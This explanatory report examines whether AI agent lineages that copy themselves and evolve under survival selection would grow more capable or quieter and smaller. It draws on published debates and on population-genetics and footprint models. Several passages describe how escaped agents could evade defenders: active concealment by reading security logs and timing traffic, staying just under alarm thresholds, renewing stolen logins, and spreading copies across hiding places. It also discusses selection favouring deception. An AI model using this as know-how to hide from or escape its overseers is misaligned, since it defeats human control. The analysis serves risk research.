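# Would AI lineages selected for survival grow more capable, or quieter and smaller?

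## The question and the two predictions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step on a computer, such as running a command, writing a file, opening a web page or sometimes spending money. Agents normally run where their owners put them and stop when their owners stop them. An agent that could install working copies of itself on other machines without anyone's approval would be harder to predict. If the copies differed, some would last longer and spread further than others, and the survivors would produce the next generation. This would be evolution by natural selection, and researchers disagree about what sort of agent it would produce.

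The two predictions disagree about which kind of survivor a lineage (an agent together with its copies and modified descendants) would come to resemble. Two hypothetical distant descendants of one self-copying agent show the difference. The first runs on forty machines, some of which it pays for by doing freelance programming, and it has learned bookkeeping and passable Portuguese, neither of which its ancestor knew. The second sits on one office computer, in a folder nobody opens. It runs for two minutes a night to renew the stolen login it depends on, and every few months it copies itself to a neighbouring machine. It could no longer write a working program.

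### What an agent can pass on

The parts of an agent differ enormously in size. Its model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and most of what the agent can do depends on them. The prompt is the standing text (instructions, goals and notes) that the model receives before it starts work. The agent code is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools and feeds the results back. Many agents also have a memory file, and some have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model.

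*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that may persist from one generation of a lineage to the next. The heritable material depends on what the parent copies. An agent that calls a company's model over the internet can copy its prompt and code, perhaps a few megabytes, but the weights stay on the company's servers. All its descendants therefore run on the same model, and selection can alter only the text and software around it. An agent that carries its own weights can also pass on changes to those, but each copy is much larger, since nine billion weights at two bytes each take up 18 gigabytes. An unsaved conversation is lost when the copy that held it is gone. Offspring also don't inherit a parent's fast computer, because they run on whatever hardware they are copied to.

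Inheritance is one of three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes his wording.

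A small example shows how the three work together. An agent has 100 copies, and 50 of them have a line in their prompt that makes them pause whenever someone is using the machine. In a month, owners find and delete 10 of the pausing copies and 30 of the others, and every survivor then makes one copy. Now 80 of the 120 copies pause. After another month at the same rates, 128 of 160 do, or four in five. This would happen even if no copy wanted anything. But if each new copy wrote its prompt without using its parent's, the deletions would not affect the share of new copies that pause.

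Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In benchmark selection, a designer scores variants on tasks and decides which ones to copy. In survival selection, no one scores the variants, and they multiply or vanish depending on whether they keep running and obtain resources. Both processes satisfy the conditions, and in both a variant's fitness is the number of surviving copies it is expected to contribute to later generations. We therefore can't predict from the conditions alone which traits will spread.

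### Capability, footprint and concealment

General capability means performance across many tasks, including tasks that played no part in selection. A lineage that spreads by guessing passwords may get better at guessing them, but it has gained general capability only if it also gets better at unrelated tasks, such as summarising contracts.

An agent's footprint is the compute, memory, network traffic and money that it visibly uses on its hosts. It is more useful to measure this per copy, since a million small copies may together use more electricity than one large one.

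An agent can conceal itself passively or actively. A passive agent, like the one in the office computer, escapes notice by doing little, and it needs no information about who might be looking. An active agent models the observer and adapts to it. For example, it reads the security software's logs, works out what triggers an alarm, and sends its traffic while the nightly backup is running.

None of these definitions includes capability, so a lineage could become both more capable and stealthier. A large model that runs for one minute a day keeps all its abilities and uses little computing time. A crude script that copies itself as fast as the network allows has almost no ability, but any administrator will quickly notice its footprint. In practice the traits are probably related, because bigger models need more memory and active concealment takes at least enough intelligence to anticipate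 the observer. The strength of these relationships has to be measured.

### Two curves

In testable form, the predictions are about how two quantities change over generations. The first, *C(g)*, is the average score of a sample of the lineage's living copies at generation *g* on a fixed set of held-out tasks unrelated to how the lineage spreads or hides. Every copy gets the same allowance of computing time for these tasks, so that an agent that normally uses little is not scored lower for it. The second, *F(g)*, is the average of the computing resources each copy uses on its real host.

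- **Capability prediction:** *C(g)* climbs over many generations, much as it does when designers evolve agents against benchmarks. *F(g)* may go either way.
- **Quiet prediction:** *F(g)* falls or settles at a low level, activity narrows to a few habits that keep the copies running, and *C(g)* stays flat or declines.

Raw curves could mislead in two ways. Small populations change by luck, so an experimenter would need a control lineage whose copies survive at random. A lineage might also improve by switching to a better model that some company has released, and the company's engineers deserve the credit for that imported capability. The experimenter could subtract it by running the descendants' prompts and code on the ancestor's model and seeing how much of the gain remains.

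*C* could also rise while *F* fell. The quiet prediction would then be right about size but wrong about ability, and defenders would face the hardest kind of lineage to deal with, one that grows more capable as it shrinks.

### Who predicts what

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known evolutionary argument about AI. As Boudry and Friederich reconstruct it, the argument starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. There are many different AI systems, new ones keep features of old ones, and some features spread more than others, so selection already acts on AI through the market. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, because altruism evolves only in special circumstances such as kinship or the exchange of favours. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will hold between people and much more capable machines. He concludes that competition will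 favour agents that deceive people, protect themselves and gather power, and that it could do so quickly because software generations are short.

Growing capability is more an assumption of this argument than a conclusion. Hendrycks is predicting what capable agents will be like. He expects them to be deceptive, so he also expects a good deal of what this report calls active concealment.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more direct statement about capability in a *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The three expect evolvable AI to be selected for cognitive capacity, and they expect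 this to weaken human control. But *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, includes a figure caption that places that expectation in the breeder scenario, where people select for cognitive capacity because they want cleverer products.

For the ecosystem scenario, the abstract lists cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, which appear "even in very simple systems". The institute's summary adds the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. These examples are closer to the prediction that lineages grow quieter and smaller. The authors do not rule out growth, though. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes a passage in which they describe a threshold of complexity beyond which AI could evolve towards still more complexity, and which they regard as a more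 important milestone than human-level intelligence.

The quiet prediction has a less authoritative source, the Substack post *Darwin's LLMs* by bturtel. In listing the traits that selection would favour in escaped AI models, bturtel puts stealth first. The models might limit their resource use and copy themselves slowly to avoid prompting an investigation. The list also includes intelligence because, bturtel argues, more capable models will find more ways to survive, copy themselves and evade countermeasures. The post therefore supports half of each prediction. The other half of the quiet prediction, that general capability would stay flat, is an inference. If an ability uses compute without helping copies survive, selection for survival would not favour keeping it. Whether most abilities are like that is an open empirical question.

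### Breeders, ecosystems and a quarrel in *PNAS*

Boudry and Friederich had made nearly the same distinction before the April paper, in terms of domestication. Their test is who controls reproduction. Animals are domestic when people decide which ones breed, and feral once they regain control of their own breeding. By this test AI is domestic, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving varied copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that domestic does not mean safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs.

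Their objection to Hendrycks follows from this. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding, to establish that AI is under selection, but then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds turned out meek. The objection is good, and it also applies to any forecast that infers the results of survival selection from those of benchmark selection, or the reverse.

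Müller, Steels and Szathmáry found the comparison with farm animals too comforting. Breeders chose livestock for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can keep control of the herd. Intelligence does affect control, and they warn that selecting for it risks "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that chess programs are no harder to control after decades of selection for better play. Chess is a weak test, though, because the programs improve only at chess, which doesn't help them copy themselves or get past a guard.

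Boudry and the *PNAS* paper also disagree about what counts as breeding. The paper points to models whose weights anyone can download. Users, hobbyists and competitors all choose among the variants, and the paper argues that this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Attackers, for instance, may favour variants that slip past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Crop varieties and dog breeds came from thousands of uncoordinated choices, and an attacker who breeds models for offence gets what the attacker wanted. The paper also sees the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, as moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the tests that decide which agents have offspring. He seems right about what the word means. But a spammer who keeps whichever bots get through the filter is breeding for concealment,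 so human control of reproduction does not by itself mean that general capability increases.

Losing human control would not guarantee blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich consider agents that understand their own situation and plan their own descendants, deciding which features to keep and which to drop. Such a lineage would be its own breeder, even in the wild. If it tested its offspring on a broad range of tasks before releasing them, it would be running benchmark selection without people. This possibility supports the capability prediction, but the two-scenario scheme leaves it out.

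Boudry brought his case to a magazine audience in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in *Quillette*, and *PNAS* then printed a condensed version as a letter. By this stage the argument was mostly about timing. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view of how near it is "overstated". Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published on 2 July, appeals to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the worst outcome is the collapse of society. They add that even breeders can fail, because people testing a complex system see only its behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic fault. They also argue that deception could give AI systems leverage over people and, eventually, a way into the ecosystem scenario. Laboratory systems have already copied themselves, they note, though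 they concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution".

Boudry was unmoved on most points. He argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the precautionary principle ignores the cost of forgoing a technology, and that it did real harm when governments used it against nuclear power and vaccines. He defends judging by outward behaviour, as breeders did for millennia before anyone understood genes. He also says that language models only appear to deceive, because whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. That may well be true of a chatbot that its maker runs and replaces, but it is not true of the case at issue here, a self-copying agent whose next copy exists only if nobody finds the present one. Boudry does not claim otherwise. He accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce real drives, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.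 He expects that some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or malice, and that the result would be a long contest with defenders, like the one over computer viruses.

In a letter to *PNAS* a week after the reply, Rana and Singh tried to make the distinction usable for inspectors. They would examine a whole agent system for five properties: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether prompts, code or other material persist across them, whether it has some means of variation, what pressures select among the variants, and how much access it has to browsers, cloud accounts or robots. Their summary question, "Can this system become a lineage?", is useful because the two camps could answer it without agreeing on what counts as a breeder.

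### Has it happened?

As of October 2026, nobody had documented a self-sustaining, evolving population of AI agents outside a laboratory. Scientific American reported that year on an AI-driven "worm" that its makers called self-sustaining, but it was a research prototype. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described a replication test the same year by the research group Palisade as a sign of where AI hacking tools were heading more than a case of AI breaking loose.

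OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside any test environment. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, published in *TIME*, Perrigo (2026) nevertheless treated the attack as a hint that an escape might be coming. On 9 October, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorted such incidents into types and wrote that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical. Three days later, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated from laboratory tests that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices.

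An escape would not by itself show that AI agents were evolving. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, and that an agent that made perfect copies could likewise spread around the world without evolving. To document evolution, investigators would have to recover several generations, find inherited differences between them, and show that some variants had outlasted others because of those differences.

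## What survival selection rewards: lasting, copying and taking resources

"One variant outlasted another" could mean that a single copy ran longer, that its lineage avoided dying out, or that its lineage grew faster. A trait that helps with one of these can hurt another. For example, a copy that never reproduces takes few risks and may run for years, but its lineage ends when an owner wipes the disk.

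### Three kinds of survival

The birth-death process, a standard model of populations, separates these meanings. Each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of *b* per month, and owners remove it at a rate of *d* per month (the removal rate). Copies don't affect one another. A copy runs for 1/*d* months on average. Sagitov and Shaimerdenova (2012), in *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition*, give the textbook results for the whole lineage. A lineage that starts with *m* copies has an average size of *m* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*) after *t* months, so its growth rate is *b* − *d*. If *b* is at most *d*, the lineage is certain to die out. If *b* is greater, it dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)^*m*.

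The extinction formula for a single copy follows from what happens to that copy next. Let *q* be the chance that its lineage eventually dies out. The copy is either removed, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or reproduces, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). Reproduction leaves two copies, and both their lineages die out with probability *q*². So *q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*). The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*, and *d*/*b* is the correct one when copying outpaces removal.

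Three invented lineages show how far the meanings can diverge:

| Lineage | *b* | *d* | Average life of a copy | Growth per month | Extinction risk from 1 copy | Extinction risk from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 0 | 0.02 | 50 months | −0.02 | certain | certain |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 months | 0.2 | 33% | 0.002% |
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 months | 0.2 | 80% | 11% |

The dormant lineage has the longest-lived copies, but it eventually dies out. The slow and fast lineages grow equally quickly on average, but four out of five fast lineages that start from one copy die out. The averages match because the surviving fast lineages end up about 3.3 times as large as the surviving slow ones.

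One clear benefit of fast turnover is a quicker response to selection. Of two populations with the same growth rate, the one with more births and deaths responds sooner (Vinton and Vasseur, 2020, *Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates*). The fast lineage here makes more than three times as many new copies per month as a slow lineage of the same size, and each new copy is a chance for something to change.

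Crowding helps the slow lineage relative to the fast one. Sagitov and Shaimerdenova add deaths from competition, so that the population stops growing at a certain size. Extinction is then eventually certain, but it can take an extremely long time. With room for about 40 copies, their approximation puts the time to extinction at roughly thirty years for the fast lineage and more than twenty million years for the slow one. No real removal rate would stay constant for that long, but the gap shows how much luck affects a small population with high turnover.

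The disadvantage grows when the population is split into small groups, as agents spread over many office networks might be. Komarova and Wodarz (2025), in *Population structure reverses selection of variants*, studied variants that reproduce and die faster by the same factor. In one simulation with groups of about 20, a variant that had 1% more offspring over its lifetime than its rivals took over. When it kept that advantage but reproduced and died five times as fast, it stayed rare. The effect disappears when the groups are large. So chance alone can favour slow, long-lived copies, which fits part of the quiet prediction but doesn't show whether those copies would be capable.

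### The Price equation

To predict what happens to cleverness, we need to connect fitness to a trait that may have little to do with it. George Price found a general way to do this in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives its usual form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait of a copy, such as its score on held-out tasks, and *w* is the copy's fitness. A bar means the population average, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.

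The first term on the right, the covariance, is the contribution of selection. It is positive if copies with higher scores tend to leave more descendants, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The second term is the contribution of transmission. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's score and the average score of its descendants, and E averages this difference over all parents, weighted by fitness, so a parent with no descendants adds nothing.

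We can apply this to the earlier example, in which 50 of 100 copies pause whenever someone is using the machine. After a month of deletions and copying, there are 80 pausing copies and 40 others, so their fitnesses are 1.6 and 0.8, with an average of 1.2. If the pausing copies score 40 on the held-out tasks and the others score 50, the covariance between fitness and score is −2. Dividing this by the average fitness gives a fall of about 1.7 points in the average score, from 45 to 43.3. General capability is a correlated trait here. Owners deleted copies without regard to it, but it fell because the copies with the useful habit happened to be the weaker ones.

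Changes made during copying could reverse the decline. Suppose each parent tidies up the code of its new copy, raising the copy's score by 4 points. Half of the 120 agents are new copies, so this adds 2 points to the average, and average capability now rises by about 0.3 points. In general, average capability can rise only if more capable copies leave more descendants or if copying tends to improve capability, and the gain from one must exceed any loss from the other.

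Ordinary file copying makes no improvements and almost no errors. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that the transmission term vanishes when copying is exact. A lineage of exact copies can then improve only by selection among the variants it already has. Agents that rewrite their offspring can also create new variants. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) studied coding agents that modified their own programs over 40 generations, comparing a standard version with one that forecast the effects of each change and could revise the change before testing it. On 166 held-out coding tasks, of which the initial agent solved about 16%, the standard version gained a median of 5.4 percentage points and the forecasting version gained 13.3. Both versions chose parents by the same rule, so the extra gain came from the way the agents made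 their offspring. However, people had chosen the tests, and an agent in the wild might rewrite its offspring for something other than coding ability.

Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the Price equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank, who quotes them, agrees that it is an identity, true of any population by definition, but defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. The equation shows that capability need not rise just because evolution is at work. To work out whether the covariance will be positive, we also need some account of how an agent's traits affect copying and removal.

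### A model of footprint

The following model is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. A copy with footprint *f* uses its resources to make new copies at a rate of *a*√*f* per month, where *a* is its yield. The square root gives diminishing returns, so four times the footprint produces only twice the copies. Owners remove copies at a rate of *kf* + *d*₀, where *k* is the removal that each unit of footprint brings and *d*₀ is a fixed loss that has nothing to do with footprint, such as old computers going to the scrapyard. The growth rate is the difference:

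*r*(*f*) = *a*√*f* − *kf* − *d*₀

Growth is fastest at the footprint where one more unit adds as much removal as copying. That unit adds *a*/(2√*f*) to copying and *k* to removal. The two are equal at *f* = *a*²/(4*k*²), where the growth rate is *a*²/(4*k*) − *d*₀.

With *a* = 0.4, *k* = 0.05 and *d*₀ = 0.5, a lineage grows fastest at a footprint of 16, where its growth rate is 0.3. A lineage that starts from a single copy is least likely to die out at a footprint of 10, where the growth rate is about 0.26. An individual copy lasts longest at a footprint of zero, but then it never reproduces. A young lineage with few copies is therefore more likely to survive if its copies have a somewhat smaller footprint than the one that would be best for it later.

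If defenders get better at noticing activity and *k* doubles to 0.1, copies that keep a footprint of 16 shrink in number at a rate of 0.5 per month. The best footprint falls to 4, but copies with that footprint still shrink in number at a rate of 0.1 per month. By the formula that Sagitov and Shaimerdenova give for shrinking populations, a population of a thousand copies with a footprint of 4 would last about 53 months on average.

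Higher yield could save the lineage. If *a* rises from 0.4 to about 0.447, the best footprint is 5 and the population holds steady. To return to a growth rate of 0.3, *a* would have to reach about 0.566, with a footprint of 8. The survivors would then be half the size of their ancestors and get about 40% more out of the same resources. So heavier removal can select for both a smaller footprint and better use of resources. If the higher yield came from general capability, the prediction that lineages grow more capable and the prediction that they grow quieter and smaller would both be partly right.

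The lineage would have to find the improvement before it ran out of copies. Vinton and Vasseur simulated populations of about 35 individuals in changing environments. The populations were more likely to survive by adapting when the change affected births than when it affected deaths. If the same holds for agents, deleting running copies would leave a lineage less chance to adapt than making new copies harder to install would.

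### When capability pays

In the model so far, yield is just a number, and nothing ties it to general capability. To add that tie, let *a*, *k* and *d*₀ all depend on capability *c*, and write *a*′, *k*′ and *d*₀′ for how much each changes when *c* goes up by one unit. If each copy uses the footprint that is best for it, the growth rate is *a*²/(4*k*) − *d*₀. Differentiating with respect to *c* shows that more capability means faster growth when

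(*a*²/4*k*)(2*a*′/*a* − *k*′/*k*) > *d*₀′

The factor *a*²/4*k* is the surplus, the growth a copy would have with no fixed loss. It multiplies everything in the bracket, so capability helps most where conditions are already good.

The first term in the bracket, 2*a*′/*a*, is twice the proportional gain in yield. The gain is doubled because, at the best footprint, removal due to footprint cancels half of all copying. The full copying rate is therefore twice the surplus, so raising it by 1% raises the surplus by 2%. This term is large if a more capable agent is better at earning money, finding machines to run on or getting more done with the same processor.

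The second term, *k*′/*k*, is the proportional change in how much removal each unit of footprint brings. It is negative, and therefore helps, if capability lets an agent disguise its activity, and positive if capable agents do more conspicuous things.

On the other side, *d*₀′ is the increase in fixed loss. Suppose greater capability needs a bigger model, which takes up disk space and memory even when the agent is idle. If owners notice this idle use as readily as they notice activity, each extra unit of it adds *k* to the fixed loss. But *d*₀′ may be negative, for instance if a more capable agent keeps backups and moves off old computers before someone throws them away.

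Suppose one step up in capability raises yield by 5%, has no effect on *k*, and adds 0.05 to the fixed loss. With the original numbers, the surplus is 0.8, so the step adds 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 and is worth taking because this exceeds the added loss. After *k* doubles, the surplus is 0.4 and the same step adds only 0.04, which is less than the added loss. If that loss came from the weight of a bigger model, it would also double, to 0.10.

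This complicates the hopeful case for the capability prediction, in which pressure from defenders forces agents to get smarter. In this model, heavier removal makes higher yield necessary for survival, but it also halves the extra growth from each improvement in yield. Improvements that need few resources, such as tidier code, still spread, but a larger model no longer adds enough growth to make up for the resources it uses. A lineage may therefore die out because it needs an improvement that selection will not build up in small steps.

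The condition also shows why general capability might stay flat while an agent gets better at living off its hosts. For example, a trick for reusing stolen passwords raises *a* without raising *c*. *a*′ is large only if the abilities that help with unrelated tasks also help the agent get resources. That seems plausible for an agent that does freelance programming, since clients bring varied problems, but much less plausible for one that renews a single login every night.

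### How far the assumptions hold

The model has a best footprint between the smallest and largest possible only because returns diminish. If copying were proportional to footprint, each copy would do best at one of those extremes. If returns diminish more slowly, the best footprint still falls as *k* rises, but by more. When *k* doubles, the best footprint falls by a factor of 4 with √*f* and by a factor of 32 with *f* raised to the power 0.8.

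Some theoretical work suggests that agents get diminishing returns from spending computing time on looking for improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that generates several variants of its behaviour each generation and keeps the best. Each additional variant speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. In one simulation, the agent closed most of the gap to the ideal behaviour in 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. When generating variants uses resources, the strategy that uses the fewest overall is to generate a limited number, and that number is smaller on harder problems.

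At the bottom of the range, though, returns probably increase, because a language model that does not fit in memory may fail to run at all rather than do part of the work. Below that point, becoming slightly smaller brings no benefit, and a lineage would have to jump to a different, smaller model. The gradual decline in footprint from 16 to 4 could then become an abrupt drop.

The assumption that removal rises in proportion to footprint is weaker. Many alarms go off only above a threshold, such as a set amount on a cloud bill. Suppose owners in the example never notice a footprint under 6. A copy just below that threshold suffers only the fixed loss and grows at about 0.48 per month, much faster than the previous maximum of 0.3. Selection would move copies to just under the threshold and keep them there. Defenders would have to lower the threshold to shrink these copies, because a stricter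 response above it wouldn't affect them.

Copying can also attract attention. Komarova and Wodarz list organisms in which faster reproduction comes with higher mortality, including viruses, tumour cells and insects, and biologists who study virulence describe a similar trade-off in parasites that harm the hosts they depend on. Suppose an owner has a 20% chance of finding and deleting the parent each time it copies itself. In the original example, this slows growth as much as cutting the yield by a fifth. The best footprint drops from 16 to about 10, and growth falls from 0.3 to 0.012. So a modest risk in spreading can matter more than a lot of ordinary monitoring.

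The least realistic assumption is that owners remove copies independently. One update to a widely used security program can delete every copy with the same telltale file at once. Lo and Zhao's model shows the effect of this shared risk. Suppose that agents can hide in either of two places, that defenders clear out one of them in each generation, and that every surviving copy leaves two descendants. Defenders spare the first place 60% of the time. A lineage that puts all its copies there grows by 20% per generation on average, but it dies out the first time defenders clear that place. A lineage that puts 60% of its copies in the first place and 40% in the second grows by only about 2% per generation in the long run, but it never loses every copy.

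Lo and Zhao prove that this split, which matches the odds, gives the fastest long-run growth. They measure growth by the average of its logarithm, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next and a single zero wipes out all earlier gains. Under shared risk, selection among lineages therefore favours variety, and the extinction formula above overstates how much safety extra copies add, since ten identical copies may be hardly safer than one.

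### When agents design their successors

In the footprint model, a variant has a fixed fitness and its offspring resemble it. An agent that writes its own successor can break that resemblance in a single generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case as an infinite tree of all possible programs, in which each program produces successors with certain probabilities and no line ever returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants. People control that fitness but not what each program designs.

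In the long run, selection favors lineages with a higher lineage exponent, Harris's term for the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation. If we count all of a program's descendants after *s* generations, including only growth due to fitness, the *s*th root of that number usually settles on the exponent as *s* grows. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A has 3 descendants and B has 512. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's lineage takes over even though A did better at first.

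Engineers have met the same problem in practice. A coding agent with a high benchmark score may write poor successors, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding system from 2025, scores each agent by the performance of all its descendants, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. It can be hard to establish which of two agents is the better designer. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports a test in which an agent found by automated search and one built by engineers each tried to improve the same starting program. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the experimenters called inconclusive.

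A program's lineage exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes the program's own. Evolution in Harris's model therefore works by weeding out branches that lose the original program's growth potential. These branches may do well for a while, but if all the exponents exist, their share of the population falls to zero.

Selection does not guarantee that fitness rises. Harris gives a simple counterexample in which each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. There is nothing to select among, so fitness can fall to zero. Biologists usually expect fitness to rise because of a theorem by Ronald Fisher, which holds when offspring are identical to their parents. Agents that design their own successors are far from meeting that condition.

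Harris then finds a condition under which fitness does rise, which he calls η-locking (η is the Greek letter eta). Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only locked copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, average fitness converges on that limit. This happens because locked copies of the best program so far keep multiplying at its old rate, however badly later designs turn out, while worse programs multiply more slowly.

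Under a weaker guarantee, where every program has only a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth is at least η times the maximum, but average fitness can rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not eliminate the failures. A much fitter new program can outgrow all the older locked copies and then fill most of the next generation with useless offspring, and this can happen repeatedly.

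An escaped agent could easily make exact copies of its files, but these would not meet the locking condition if they could still rewrite their successors. The agent would have to permanently switch off self-modification in some of its offspring. It might have good reason to do so, since a careless rewrite could ruin a successful lineage.

Even with locking, the theorem is about fitness, and fitness means capability only if whoever allots the computing power rewards capability. In Harris's model, people allot it, and he proves that if deceiving them gets a program more computing power, selection will favour deception along with capability. In the wild, fitness would be whatever keeps copies running, and the fittest program in the tree might be a tiny script. The theorem also requires each program's fitness to stay constant. A locked copy in the wild would lose fitness as defenders learned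 to recognise it, and because locked copies never change, a description of one would be enough to find the others.

Agents that can evaluate their own successors may not need to wait for selection. Lo and Zhao simulated a population in which only one agent in 10,000 began with the right behaviour for a changed environment. With selection alone, it took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the lost growth. When the other agents could learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22, and when they could also test one variant per generation, it took about 6. These agents had an evaluator with the right target. If the target is wrong, more searching only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection still corrects the population eventually, as long as some better-adapted agents remain, but slowly when the error is small. For example, if the ideal split between two behaviours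 is 60/40 and the agents aim for 55/45, the remaining loss of growth takes about 68 generations to halve. A self-designing lineage that valued general capability for its own sake could therefore keep building it for a long time, as long as the extra ability reduced its chances of survival only slightly.

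## How benchmark selection raises capability

The capability prediction gets much of its appeal from systems built since 2023 in which people score prompts or programs and copy the good ones, so that they improve over generations. These systems are examples of the breeder scenario. In all of them, the language model's weights stay fixed and only text and code are inherited, so agents improve only in how they use the model.

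### Evolving prompts and designs

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) evolved the instructions that a language model receives along with a question. Each member of the population has two task prompts, which the model applies in sequence, and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite task prompts (for example, "Make a variant of the prompt"). The program picks two members, scores them on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. In the simplest kind of mutation, the model writes the copy by following the winner's mutation prompt. In another kind, the model rewrites the mutation prompt first. A typical run took 50 members through 20 to 30 generations.

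A mutation prompt isn't used to answer questions, so it has no score of its own. It spreads as a correlated trait, because it is copied along with the task prompts it helped produce.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 83.9% with the best evolved prompt and 60.5% with a leading prompt that people had designed. The evolved prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so it can't have taught the model any arithmetic. A search over prompts can only draw out ability that the model's weights already hold.

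Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) moved the search from prompts to whole programs. In ADAS, a designer model reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, which initially holds a few hand-written agents. The designer describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code and checks twice that the design is new. The new agent then answers a set of validation questions, and if it crashes, the designer has up to five attempts to fix it. The agent goes into the archive with its score, good or bad, and the designer reads the longer archive before trying again.

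The resulting agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a maths test. On a set of visual puzzles, the winning design combined ideas from the 5th, 11th and 12th attempts, which had not scored especially well.

Inheritance may not account for much of this. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran the same kind of search on four benchmarks and varied what the designer could read. The starting agents scored 49.0% on test questions. When the designer saw the whole archive, as in the original search, the best agents averaged 52.2%. When it saw only the seven starting agents, and so could not build on its own earlier attempts, they averaged 55.9%. When it saw the seven best agents so far, they averaged 55.2%. With three runs per condition, the difference between 55.9% and 55.2% is too small to tell the two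 methods apart, so most of the gain seems to have come from making many attempts and keeping the best one.

### An agent that edits its own code

The designer in ADAS never changes, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites itself. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead.

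The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a coding task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Every working child joins the archive, even one that scores worse than its parent. The system discards the others, which made up almost half of all children in the main run.

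Parents are drawn at random, with a probability proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and it is almost as likely to be picked as the second agent if that one is still childless. Every working agent keeps some chance of being picked unless it solves every task.

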